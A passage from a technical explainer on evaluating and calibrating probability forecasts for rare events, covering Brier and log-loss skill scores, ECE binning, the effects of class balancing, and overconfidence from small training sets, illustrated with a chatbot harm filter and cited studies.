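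The same problem arises within a single test set that mixes common and rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions, and gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions, and gets a better score of about 0.10. The Brier score therefore rewards a moderate improvement on the 50% questions more than perfect prediction of the rare events. The gap is smaller with NLL. If the second forecaster achieves the 0.15 with calibrated predictions of 82% and 18%, the two forecasters' NLLs are 0.347 and 0.338.

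A skill score puts the base-rate forecaster at zero and a perfect forecast at one:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the base-rate forecast)

Logarithmic skill score = 1 − (NLL / NLL of the base-rate forecast)

*Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts* (2011) defines Brier skill and logarithmic skill using the frequency of events in the test data as the base rate. The filter with a Brier score of 0.009 has a Brier skill of 9%, and the one with a score of 0.10 has a skill of 60%. The forecaster who always forecasts 0.1% has a Brier skill of −0.8% and a logarithmic skill of −25%.

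### Objections to skill scores

Skill scores adjust for the base rate but not for how predictable the individual cases are. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model whose predictions were off by up to 0.2 had a median Brier score of 0.179. In another, the true probabilities clustered around 50%, and a model whose predictions matched them exactly scored 0.200. The base rate was 50% in both, so the flawed model has a skill score of 28% and the perfect one 20%.

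When events are rare, the best achievable skill score may be low. About 7% of the people in Hoessly's osteoporosis data had the disease, and forecasting each person's true probability gave a median Brier score of 0.054. Forecasting the base rate for everyone gives about 0.065, so the true probabilities have a skill score of only about 17%.

Pooling can also make an unskilled forecaster appear skilled. In the example of the 100 forecasting questions, a forecaster who says 50% for every question of the first kind and 5% for every question of the second has no skill on either kind. But the base rate for the whole set is 27.5%, so the pooled reference score is 0.199. The forecaster's score is 0.149, which gives a skill of 25%.

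When positives are few, the score is also unstable. Suppose a calibrated filter rates 2% of requests 30% likely to be harmful and all the others about 0.4%, which gives a base rate of 1% and a true Brier skill of 17%. In a test of 1,000 requests, 20 would typically get the higher rating, and about six of those would be harmful. Suppose that four of the other 980 are harmful, as expected. The result then depends on the 20:

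| Harmful among the 20 | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0070 | −0.5% |
| 6 (expected) | 0.0082 | 17% |
| 9 | 0.0094 | 27% |

In more than one test in five, the number of harmful requests would be at least as far from six as it is in the top and bottom rows. The Brier score gets worse down the table while the skill score improves, because each additional harmful request also worsens the base-rate forecast's score. In a test of only 100 requests, there is a 37% chance that none is harmful, and the skill score is then undefined because its denominator is zero.

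Hoessly found a milder version of this instability at 300 cases. In three simulated settings, predictions that equalled the true probabilities scored worse than the base-rate forecast in 2% to 6% of test sets.

A Brier skill score that uses the test set's base rate as its reference forecast isn't a proper scoring rule, even though the Brier score is. Dividing by the reference score gives more weight to test sets that happen to contain few positives, and lower forecasts score better on those. If 1,000 cases each have a 1% probability of being positive, a forecaster would maximize the expected skill score by stating about 0.89%. The incentive to understate the probability shrinks as the test set grows. Evaluators can avoid it by fixing the reference forecast in advance and reporting the difference between the classifier's and the reference's Brier scores on the same cases, instead of their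 ratio.

### The majority class fills the bins

Top-class ECE sorts predictions by confidence, and with a base rate of 1% nearly all of them are confident predictions of "harmless". Suppose the filter sorts 10,000 requests as follows:

| Stated probability of harm | Requests | Harmful | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 20% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 9,600 | 20 | 0.2% |

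The filter is badly wrong about the requests that matter most, because only half of those to which it gives an 80% probability of harm are harmful. But top-class ECE treats a 20% probability of harm as 80% confidence in "harmless", so it puts the first two groups in the same bin. The filter classifies 50 + 270 = 320 of those 400 requests correctly, or 80%, which exactly matches its confidence. Its predictions for the remaining 9,600 are almost perfectly calibrated, so top-class ECE is practically zero.

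Binning by the probability of harm, as class-wise measures do, separates the two groups, so their errors no longer cancel. The ECE is then about 0.006, which is still tiny because 96% of the weight falls on requests that raised no concern. A reader needs the table, or at least the gap among requests that the filter rated above some threshold, to see the problem. Comparing totals is less informative because it shows that the filter overstates harm overall (its probabilities add up to about 159 harmful requests, and there were 100) but not where.

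Splitting the cases by their true class instead would be a mistake, because the Brier score computed only on harmful requests is lowest for a filter that gives every request a 100% probability of being harmful. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier study made this mistake. That study found lower Brier scores among minority-class cases after undersampling and concluded that the probability estimates had improved, when they had only moved closer to 1.

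### A thousand test cases with ten positives

At a base rate of 1%, a test set of 1,000 requests contains only about ten harmful ones, and those ten provide most of the information. If a classifier gives every request a 1% probability of being harmful, the harmful requests account for 99% of its Brier score and 82% of its NLL.

If exactly ten are harmful, a 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the filter flags eight of the ten, the interval for the share of harmful requests it catches runs from 44% to 97%. Estimates of calibration at high probabilities are just as uncertain. A test set a tenth the size of the one in the table above would have about ten requests rated 80%. If five of them are harmful, the 95% interval for the true frequency is 19% to 81%, so the 80% rating could still be right.

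Small errors in the rare class's predicted probability are therefore easy to miss. Suppose one forecaster always states the correct 1% and another always states 0.5%. The second would have the better Brier score and the better NLL in about 22% of tests with 1,000 cases. The tenfold understatement is easier to catch, since a forecaster who always states 0.1% would beat the correct forecast in about 7% of such tests on the Brier score and 1% on NLL.

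ECE may not reveal even the tenfold error. If a filter's predictions vary slightly around the correct 1% and are split into 15 equal-mass bins, each bin would hold about 67 requests. About half of the bins would contain no harmful request, and most of the rest would contain one or two. The expected ECE is 0.010 both for this filter and for one whose predictions are ten times too low. With a single bin, it would be about 0.003 for the first filter and 0.009 for the second, so fewer bins help when positives are scarce.

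A low ECE for a rare class is weak evidence of good calibration. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports an ECE of 0.008 for tree-based models on a dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 cases. A model that assigned every case a probability of zero would have had an ECE of 0.014.

### Why balancing the training data breaks calibration

A classifier trained on data with 1% positives may never give any case a probability above 50%, so it classes everything as negative and is 99% accurate. Developers who want it to find positives often balance the training set by discarding negatives at random (undersampling), duplicating positives (oversampling) or using SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between neighbouring real ones.

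Balancing changes the base rate that the classifier learns. Suppose the developers keep every positive and a fraction β of the negatives. A case with true probability p had odds of p to 1 − p in the original data, and its odds in the new data are p to β(1 − p). The classifier therefore learns

pₛ = p / [p + β(1 − p)]

With 1% positives there are 99 negatives for each positive, so balancing requires β = 1/99 and multiplies every case's odds by 99.

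| True probability | Probability learned from balanced data |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

If the inputs were useless, the classifier would give every request a 50% probability of being positive. Its Brier score would rise from 0.0099 to 0.25, its NLL from 0.056 to 0.693 and its ECE from zero to 0.49. Duplicating positives or weighting them more heavily in training multiplies the odds in the same way. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) describes a model whose developers gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125. If a model learned the weighted odds exactly, it would give a person with a 1% risk a probability of about 56%.

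The formula is increasing in p, so a classifier that learned perfectly from balanced data would still rank cases in the same order. Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. Checking only the AUC would therefore not reveal the problem.

### Simulations and clinical data

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression in 24 simulated settings, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, between 3 and 24 predictors, and base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. They measured the calibration intercept, the amount to add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the model overstates risk. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, the medians were −4.5 or lower at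 a base rate of 1%, close to the −ln 99 = −4.6 expected from the odds calculation. Balancing never improved the median AUC at that base rate, and undersampling often reduced it.

They also showed that moving the decision threshold achieves what people want from balancing. In data on ovarian tumours, of which about 20% were malignant, a model trained on the original data detected only 31% of the cancers at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, worked about as well as balancing. With either method, the models detected roughly 70% to 75% of the cancers and correctly classified 74% to 78% of the benign tumours.

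Logistic regression is a simple model, so *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with six algorithms, including random forests (averages of many decision trees) and boosted trees. No balanced model was better calibrated on average than its unbalanced counterpart. At a base rate of 2%, the ordinary algorithms had median Brier scores of 0.02 without balancing and 0.17 to 0.22 with undersampling. Random forests trained on duplicated positives, however, often stayed well calibrated in the simulations, but not in a case study of intensive-care patients.

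Real clinical data show the same pattern. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Depending on the method, balancing raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, and it noticeably improved the AUC in only one task. In that task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

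Liu reports the most extreme case, in which undersampling the dataset with 34 positives raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set shrinking to about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a random sample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But the control sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balancing. Changing the base rate from 1.4% to 50% could alone produce an error that large. The effect of balancing is clearer in Liu's larger datasets. On one with 8,000 cases and about three negatives per positive, undersampling raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.123.

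Balancing the data before setting aside the test cases can also put copies or near-copies of the same positive in both the training and the test data. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* found that this mistake made Brier scores look better by as much as 0.184.

### Undoing the damage

Anyone who knows β can reverse the formula:

p = βpₛ / (βpₛ + 1 − pₛ)

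With β = 1/99, a predicted 50% becomes 1% again. The correction subtracts ln 99 from the log-odds. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) credits this version for undersampling to a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, and traces more general corrections to 2001 and 2002. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on logistic regression and tree-based models in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (2024). It generally improved calibration and left the AUC unchanged.

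The correction assumes that the classifier has learned the balanced probabilities accurately, and Phelps and colleagues show that it can fail when the classifier hasn't. They trained random forests to predict wildfires in part of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training cases were fires, and corrected the outputs with the formula. The predicted number of fires varied with how many negatives they kept and how many predictors each tree considered at a split, although it should have depended on neither. The largest total was more than 40% above the smallest.

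This is partly because the formula magnifies small differences near 1. In a simulation with β = 0.03, two forests had maximum predictions of 98.4% and 95.2%, which the formula turned into 65% and 37%. Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a recalibration function to data instead.

The formula doesn't work for SMOTE either, according to Liu, because interpolated positives differ from real ones, so SMOTE changes more than the number of positives. Recalibrating on held-out data worked. Averaged over Liu's five datasets, ECE was 0.052 without balancing, 0.061 with SMOTE, and 0.021 to 0.025 with SMOTE followed by recalibration. The comparison is somewhat biased in SMOTE's favor, since Liu did not report recalibrating the models trained on the original data.

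Even when the correction succeeds, balancing has no benefit unless it also improved the ranking. Carriero and colleagues adjusted the intercepts of all their models and found that the Brier scores became similar. In a few settings, some balanced random forests and support vector machines were then slightly better calibrated than the unbalanced ones. When users need probabilities, it is usually simpler to train on the original data and move the threshold.

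### Does the Brier score suit rare events?

Some critics reject the Brier score for rare events because a tenfold error has so little effect on it. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives the example of an event with a 10% probability, for which a forecast of 0% scores better than one of 25%. At any base rate p, a constant forecast f adds (f − p)² to the expected score, so always forecasting zero beats any constant forecast more than twice the true probability. If 1% of requests are harmful, always forecasting 2.1% scores worse than always forecasting 0%. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with the likelihood, which ranks forecasts in the same order as NLL.

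The Brier score is strictly proper, so a forecaster who knows the true probability still gets the best expected score by reporting it. Jewson's objection is about choosing between two wrong forecasts, which evaluators do all the time because no real classifier is exactly right.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, base a different argument on the consequences of errors. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to cure. One test finds 95% of the cases and clears 50% of healthy patients, and another finds 50% and clears 95%. Doctors should prefer the first. Yet if a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%, the first test has a worse Brier score, 0.41 against 0.14, because most patients are healthy and it wrongly flags half of them. Replacing 100% and 0%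 with the actual frequency of disease after each result narrows the gap to 0.139 against 0.117, but the second test still scores better.

Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead. If doctors treat anyone whose risk is at least t, then

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t/(1 − t)

where both shares are of all patients. At a threshold of 5%, the test that finds more cases has a net benefit of 0.169, against 0.098 for the other. Treating everybody without a test would score 0.158.

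Recent defenders of the Brier score accept these calculations but dispute the conclusion. Hoessly argues that the score measures how close predictions are to the true probabilities, not how useful they are in a clinic, and that measures of usefulness are not strictly proper. Flores and colleagues show that the two kinds of measure are more closely related than the dispute suggests. Net benefit at a threshold c equals the base rate minus L/(1 − c), where L is the average loss from decisions at that threshold. The Brier score averages the same loss over all thresholds, so the critics are objecting to the choice of thresholds, and restricting the score to a plausible range answers them.

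Their account also explains why the tenfold understatement worsens the Brier score so little. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% lead to different decisions only for people whose threshold lies between those two values, which is 0.9% of the range from 0 to 1. If the filter's users would act at thresholds between 0.1% and 2%, averaging over that range alone makes the understated forecast score 27% worse than the correct one, compared with 0.8% under the ordinary Brier score. In *Weighted Brier score*, Chan, Zheng and Zhu (2025) propose a related remedy, a score weighted by clinical usefulness that can still be split into calibration and discrimination.

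The defence is partly convincing. The Brier score is valid for rare events, but its ordinary form gives almost no weight to the thresholds at which people act on them. If nobody knows those thresholds well enough to restrict the score to them, NLL is the more sensitive check on small probabilities. Evaluators should report the number of positives in the test set alongside any score for a rare class.

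## Why does training on little data tend to produce overconfident probabilities?

Scarce training data can make a classifier overconfident even when the classes are balanced. Most classifiers learn by minimizing NLL on their training labels. With few examples, a flexible model fits chance patterns in those labels as well as real ones. Its confidence then reflects how well it predicts the training labels, which is better than it will predict new ones.

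### When a model can fit every label

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p̂ = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sum w·x is the log-odds, ln[p̂/(1 − p̂)]. Training data are linearly separable if some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side of 50%. Doubling those weights doubles every log-odds. The classifications stay the same, but every correct label gets a higher probability, so the training NLL falls. It keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it.

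Suppose the chatbot filter uses a single feature x and is trained on four requests, with harmless ones at x = −2 and −1 and harmful ones at x = 1 and 2. Suppose also that only 70% of all requests at x = 1 are harmful, and the one in the training set happens to be one of the harmful ones.

| Weight | Stated probability of harm at x = 1 | Training NLL | Expected NLL on new requests at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
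| 1 | 73% | 0.220 | 0.613 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.003 | 1.507 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00002 | 3.000 |

Nothing in the training data counts against the weight of 10, because the set contains no harmless request at x = 1.

Training stops after a finite number of steps, so the weights never become infinite. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows how fast they grow under gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the training NLL. After t steps, the size of the weights is roughly proportional to ln t, while the training NLL shrinks like 1/t. The direction of the weight vector converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, calls this distinction between scale and direction essential. Increasing the scale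 alone moves each predicted probability further from 50% without changing which side it is on, because that depends only on the direction.

If the final boundary misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out NLL eventually rises like ln t. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 images without regularization. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the held-out error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the held-out NLL rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes but was far more confident in those that remained. Soudry and colleagues' proof covers linear models and some special cases of networks. *Position* (2026) credits Lyu and Li with extending the margin result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant.

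### How many examples prevent a perfect fit

If there are at least as many features as examples, the data are almost always separable. With fewer features, separability depends on the ratio of features to examples, d/n. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) found a sharp threshold in this ratio for normally distributed features. When the two classes are equally common and the features carry no information about them, large datasets are almost always separable if d/n is above 0.5 and almost never if it is below.

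Class imbalance lowers the ratio of features to examples (d/n) above which the data become separable. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, this threshold is 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples, no dataset was separable when d/n was below 0.24, and all were when it was above 0.28. For a 1% base rate, Candès and Sur's formula gives a threshold of about 0.05. A filter trained on 500 requests, 1% of them harmful, could therefore fit every label with about 26 uninformative features.

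Informative features lower the threshold further, because labels that follow the features closely are easier to separate. For normally distributed features, Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) prove in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that the number of examples needed to avoid separation grows in proportion to d times the signal strength. A stronger signal makes the direction of the weights easier to estimate but their length harder to estimate. A classifier trained on an easy problem can therefore be accurate but overconfident.

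### Overconfidence without a perfect fit

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that overconfidence can persist even when there are too many examples to fit perfectly. They chose conditions that favour logistic regression. The features are independent and normally distributed, the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*, and there are many more examples than features. The fitted weights ŵ minimize the training NLL with no regularization.

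They define the gap at level p as p minus the actual frequency, so above 50% a positive gap means overconfidence. With normal features, it has a closed form:

gap(p) = p − E[σ((‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z)]

Here ‖w*‖ and ‖ŵ‖ are the lengths of the true and fitted weight vectors, θ is the angle between them, σ⁻¹(p) is the log-odds of p, and Z is a standard normal variable over which E averages. The formula has two parts:

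1. The factor (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ converts the stated log-odds into the average true log-odds. If the fitted vector is too long or points the wrong way, the factor is below 1 and the truth is less extreme than the prediction.
2. The term with Z represents variation in the true log-odds among cases that get the same prediction. Above 50%, σ flattens as it rises, so this variation lowers the average frequency a little more.

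Fitted vectors tend to be too long because every weight has a random error, and errors in many directions add length. With 2,000 examples, 100 features and a true length of 1, each weight's error has a variance of about 0.0024, so the 100 errors add about 0.24 to the squared length. Logistic regression also overestimates the true signal by about 5%, so the fitted length is roughly 1.2 and cos θ is roughly 0.9. A prediction of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Multiplying by 0.9/1.2 reduces this to 1.04, or 74%, and averaging over Z lowers the actual frequency to about 73%.

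Bai and colleagues prove that as d and n grow in proportion, the gap converges to a positive value for every p between 50% and 100%, provided that d/n is small enough. For small d/n, the gap is approximately C·d/n, where C depends on p and ‖w*‖ and is about 1.5 when p = 80% and ‖w*‖ = 1. If the chatbot filter used 25 such features, the version trained on 500 requests would overstate its 80% predictions by about seven percentage points, and the version trained on 50,000 by less than a tenth of a point.

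The simulations kept d at 100 and used 400, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 examples, with five datasets of each size. The gaps were calculated exactly from the formula, so no test set added noise. Logistic regression was overconfident at every size, and the gap grew as the number of examples fell. The average simulated curves were almost identical to the theoretical ones, although the theory is about infinitely large problems.

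They also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 real images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 features per image, and it was again overconfident. The overconfidence was worse when they replaced the true labels with labels drawn from a fitted logistic model. Logistic regression was then exactly the right model for the labels, so a wrong model can't have been the cause.

### Why the classical theory gives a different picture

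Textbook theory fixes the number of features and lets the number of examples, n, go to infinity. In that limit, the gap multiplied by √n follows a normal distribution with mean zero, so the classifier is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident.

The two theories are compatible because the gap has a random part of order 1/√n and a systematic part of order d/n. The random part dominates as n grows if d is fixed, but if d grows in proportion to n, the random part vanishes while the systematic part stays the same size.

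With 2,000 examples and ‖w*‖ = 1, the random part of the gap at a predicted probability of 80% has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. With 100 features, the systematic part is about seven points, so nearly every fitted model is overconfident. With five features, the systematic part would be only about 0.4 points, so random variation would make many fitted models underconfident. The classical picture therefore works well for a medical risk score with five predictors but poorly for a text classifier with hundreds.

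### How general the result is

Whether the fitted model is overconfident depends partly on the curve that converts the weighted sum into a probability. Bai and colleagues also considered curves other than the logistic curve, σ. If the curve bends downwards everywhere above 50%, as σ does, the model is overconfident at every level. They constructed a curve that bends upwards at first, and it produced underconfidence, but only for predictions between 50% and 51%.

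Overconfidence doesn't always decline in proportion to d/n. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regression to labels generated from a probit model, whose curve differs slightly from the logistic one. With very noisy labels, the data were separable below about 2.4 examples per feature. A prediction of 75% was then right only about half the time, because the weights were so large that only cases almost exactly on the boundary received such a moderate probability. As n/d increased, the gap at 75% fell but levelled off at about 0.0011. More data would not remove this remaining gap, because it comes from fitting the wrong curve. Real models are always somewhat wrong, so Clarté and colleagues don't expect overconfidence to decline to zero in general.

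### The cost in NLL

Classical theory also estimates how much NLL a fitted model loses because its training set is finite. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, give the argument for a correctly specified model with d parameters:

1. Near the true parameters, the expected test NLL rises with the square of the estimation error, measured on a scale set by how informative the data are.
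2. On that scale, each of the d parameters has an error with a variance of about 1/n.
3. Half the sum of the d squared errors is therefore d/(2n) on average.

The expected test NLL is approximately the NLL of the true probabilities plus d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. With 25 parameters, the added term is 0.025 for 500 training examples and 0.00025 for 50,000. For comparison, the filter in the ten-case example beat the base-rate forecaster by 0.053.

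On the training data, by contrast, the fitted model's NLL is about d/(2n) lower than that of the true probabilities, because the model has fitted the noise. Training NLL therefore understates test NLL by about d/n, or 0.05 for the smaller filter.

Only part of the d/(2n) is miscalibration. In the setting of Bai and colleagues, the calibration gap is proportional to d/n. A small gap raises NLL in proportion to its square, so the calibration part of the loss scales as (d/n)². A rough calculation with ‖w*‖ = 1 puts this part at about a quarter of the total when d/n is 0.05 and 7% when d/n is 0.01. The rest is refinement error, which comes from weights that point in the wrong direction. More labels would reduce this error.

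The approximation requires more than a small d/n. On the training side of the calculation, Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) show in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* that, for normal features that carry no signal, the classical distribution is accurate only if d^(3/2)/n is small. With 25 features, that quantity is 0.25 for 500 examples and 0.0025 for 50,000. With 100 features and 2,000 examples it is 0.5, so d/(2n) then gives only the order of magnitude of the loss. That order of magnitude is fairly reliable for normal features, because Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada prove that once there are comfortably enough examples to avoid separation, the loss is, with high probability, at most a constant times d/n.

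Mourtada and Gaïffas explain that if the model is misspecified, an "effective dimension" replaces d in the formula. It depends on the data and can be much larger than the number of parameters.

### Neural networks

None of these formulas applies directly to a neural network, which may have millions of parameters and still predict well. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, therefore start from a simple inequality:

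test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

This is true of any two numbers. It becomes useful because of two regularities that they found in experiments.

The first is that networks trained to minimize NLL had a training ECE close to zero, even early on, when they still misclassified many training images. A likely reason is that if a simple adjustment of the probabilities could lower the training NLL much, training would already have made it. The second is that the difference between test and training ECE was never larger than the difference between test and training error. Together they imply that

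test ECE ≲ |test error − training error|

A filter that makes no mistakes on its 500 training requests and misclassifies 12% of new ones could have an ECE of up to about 12%. If the version trained on 50,000 requests misclassifies 3% of them and 4% of new ones, its ECE should be at most about 1%.

In their main experiments, Carrell and colleagues used cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. They trained eight copies of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, each on a fixed set of between 500 and 10,000 images. They trained each copy for 100 passes through its set, without data augmentation (altered versions of the training images), and tested it on 10,000 other images. For comparison, they trained a network on about a million images, each seen only once, so that it could not memorize any.

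Among the eight networks, test ECE rose almost linearly with test error. The network that was always trained on new images kept an ECE of about 0.05 or less, even at stages of training when its test error was as high as theirs. A high error rate alone therefore doesn't cause overconfidence. The difference in calibration came from whether the network had fitted a fixed set of labels.

The network trained on 10,000 images went through both conditions. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, its training and test ECE were both below 0.05, although its test error was above 20%. After that, its test error continued to fall while its test ECE rose. By the end, most of its predictions were in the top confidence bin, and its test ECE was close to its test error.

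This is what a perfect fit leads to. As the training NLL approaches zero, the network's confidence approaches 100% on nearly every image, new ones included. Nearly all test predictions then fall in the top bin, so

test ECE ≈ 1 − accuracy = test error

Training error and training ECE are both zero at that point, so the bound holds with equality.

The bound also held for the other designs they tried, including convolutional networks and MLP-Mixers, and in a ten-class version with 25,000 training images. Carrell and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed about whether neural networks are calibrated because their networks had different gaps between training and test error. More data, smaller models and stronger augmentation should all improve calibration by narrowing that gap.

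The evidence covers fewer cases than the claim does. Carrell and colleagues say that neither regularity is universal, and they haven't proved either. They trained every network from scratch on small images, whereas developers of guard models usually fine-tune a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. The bound also assumes that training and test cases come from the same population, so it doesn't cover a filter trained on artificially balanced data. The next section describes experiments on other kinds of models and data, which test more broadly how calibration changes with the size of the training set.

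### Regularization and priors

Since oversized weights cause much of the problem, the obvious remedy is to penalize them. L2 regularization adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average training NLL, so even separable data have a finite best fit. In the example with four training requests, the best weight gives a request at x = 1 these probabilities of harm:

| Penalty λ | Stated probability | Actual frequency |
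|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 100% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 70% |
| 1 | 62% | 70% |

As the penalty gets stronger, the filter goes from overconfident to underconfident. Clarté and colleagues find the same change in their theory for many features.

Adding the penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any labels, that the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A large λ corresponds to a strong assumption that the weights are small. If that assumption is wrong, the predictions stay too close to 50%.

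Developers usually choose λ by trying several values on held-out data. Clarté and colleagues compared the λ that gave the lowest held-out error rate with the λ that gave the lowest held-out NLL. Both gave nearly the same accuracy. In most settings the NLL choice was clearly less overconfident, though it was mildly underconfident when there were very few examples per feature. The error-rate choice was better calibrated when there were more data and noisier labels. For a filter trained on 500 requests, choosing λ by NLL seems safer, though 500 requests leave few to hold out.

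### Early stopping

Gradient descent normally starts with weights at or near zero, so every prediction starts close to 50%. As the weights grow in the four-request example, the filter's prediction at x = 1 rises from 50% towards 100%, passing the correct 70%. Stopping training at that point would give a calibrated filter, and stopping earlier would give an underconfident one.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for noisy labels and at least as many features as examples. If training continues indefinitely, the test NLL goes to infinity and the mean squared distance between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. If training stops at the best moment, both the excess NLL and that distance shrink towards zero as the training set grows. The proof chooses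 that moment using the true weights, which developers don't know, so it shows what ideal tuning could achieve. Developers instead stop when the NLL on held-out data begins to rise.

Soudry and colleagues give the opposite advice: watch the held-out error rate and keep training even while the held-out NLL rises, since accuracy may still be improving. Their results with a CIFAR-10 network support this. But in a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the NLL and the error rate got worse once the model fitted every label. Label noise probably explains much of the difference, because fitting noisy labels also distorts the decision boundary. Someone who needs only a decision might follow Soudry and colleagues when labels are clean, but anyone who needs probabilities should stop training earlier or plan to recalibrate.

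Early stopping and L2 regularization have similar effects. Wu and colleagues match each stopping time with a regularization strength λ and prove that the angle between the two resulting weight vectors is at most 45 degrees and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds still allow the two methods to give quite different confidence in a particular case.

### Averaging over several models

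A single fitted model's probabilities don't account for the other models that would have fit the training data almost as well. With 500 training requests, there may be many such models, and their predictions may differ for a request that uses unfamiliar slang. Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all these models, weighting each model by its plausibility given the data and the prior.

Clarté and colleagues prove that in their setting this average is calibrated at every level of confidence, however small the training set. When data are very scarce, most of its predictions are close to 50%, and they spread out as examples are added. With ten examples per feature and moderate noise, the unregularized logistic classifier was overconfident and the Bayesian one was not, although their error rates were almost the same (17.4% and 17.3%). The guarantee requires the correct prior and noise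 level, which developers don't have. A prior that expects weaker signals than the real ones would again cause underconfidence.

An ensemble is an approximation that takes less computation. Developers train several models, for instance from different random starting points, and average their probabilities. If five filters give a request probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90%, 70% and 20%, the average is about 75%, well below the confidence of the first three. Bai and colleagues note that such averaging generally reduces overconfidence while keeping or improving accuracy. It helps only where the models disagree, so if all five filters make the same confident mistake, the average will be confidently wrong too.

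Averaging the predictions of models that are already calibrated tends to make the ensemble underconfident. For example, suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and two calibrated filters rely on independent evidence. If both give a request an 80% probability of being harmful, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%, but the average is still 80%. Combining an ensemble with strong regularization can also make it underconfident.

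Mourtada and Gaïffas propose a method that needs only two fits for each new case. In the filter, the method labels the new request "harmful", adds it to the training set and fits a regularized logistic regression, then repeats this with the label "harmless" instead. Each fit gives a probability for the label used in that fit, and dividing each probability by the sum of the two gives the prediction. If the training data don't clearly favour either label, both fits can give their label a high probability. For example, probabilities of 99% for "harmful" in the first fit and 90% for "harmless" in the second would give a predicted probability of harm of 0.99/1.89, or 52%. If the data clearly point to harm, the second fit gives "harmless" a low probability even though the request was added with that label, so the predicted probability of harm stays high.

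## What happened in experiments that varied the size of the training set?

Most classifiers became better calibrated as their training sets grew, as long as the test cases resembled the training cases. Models trained on little data were overconfident in some experiments and underconfident in others. Results also differed on how much newer pretrained models help.

### From one image per class to 5,000

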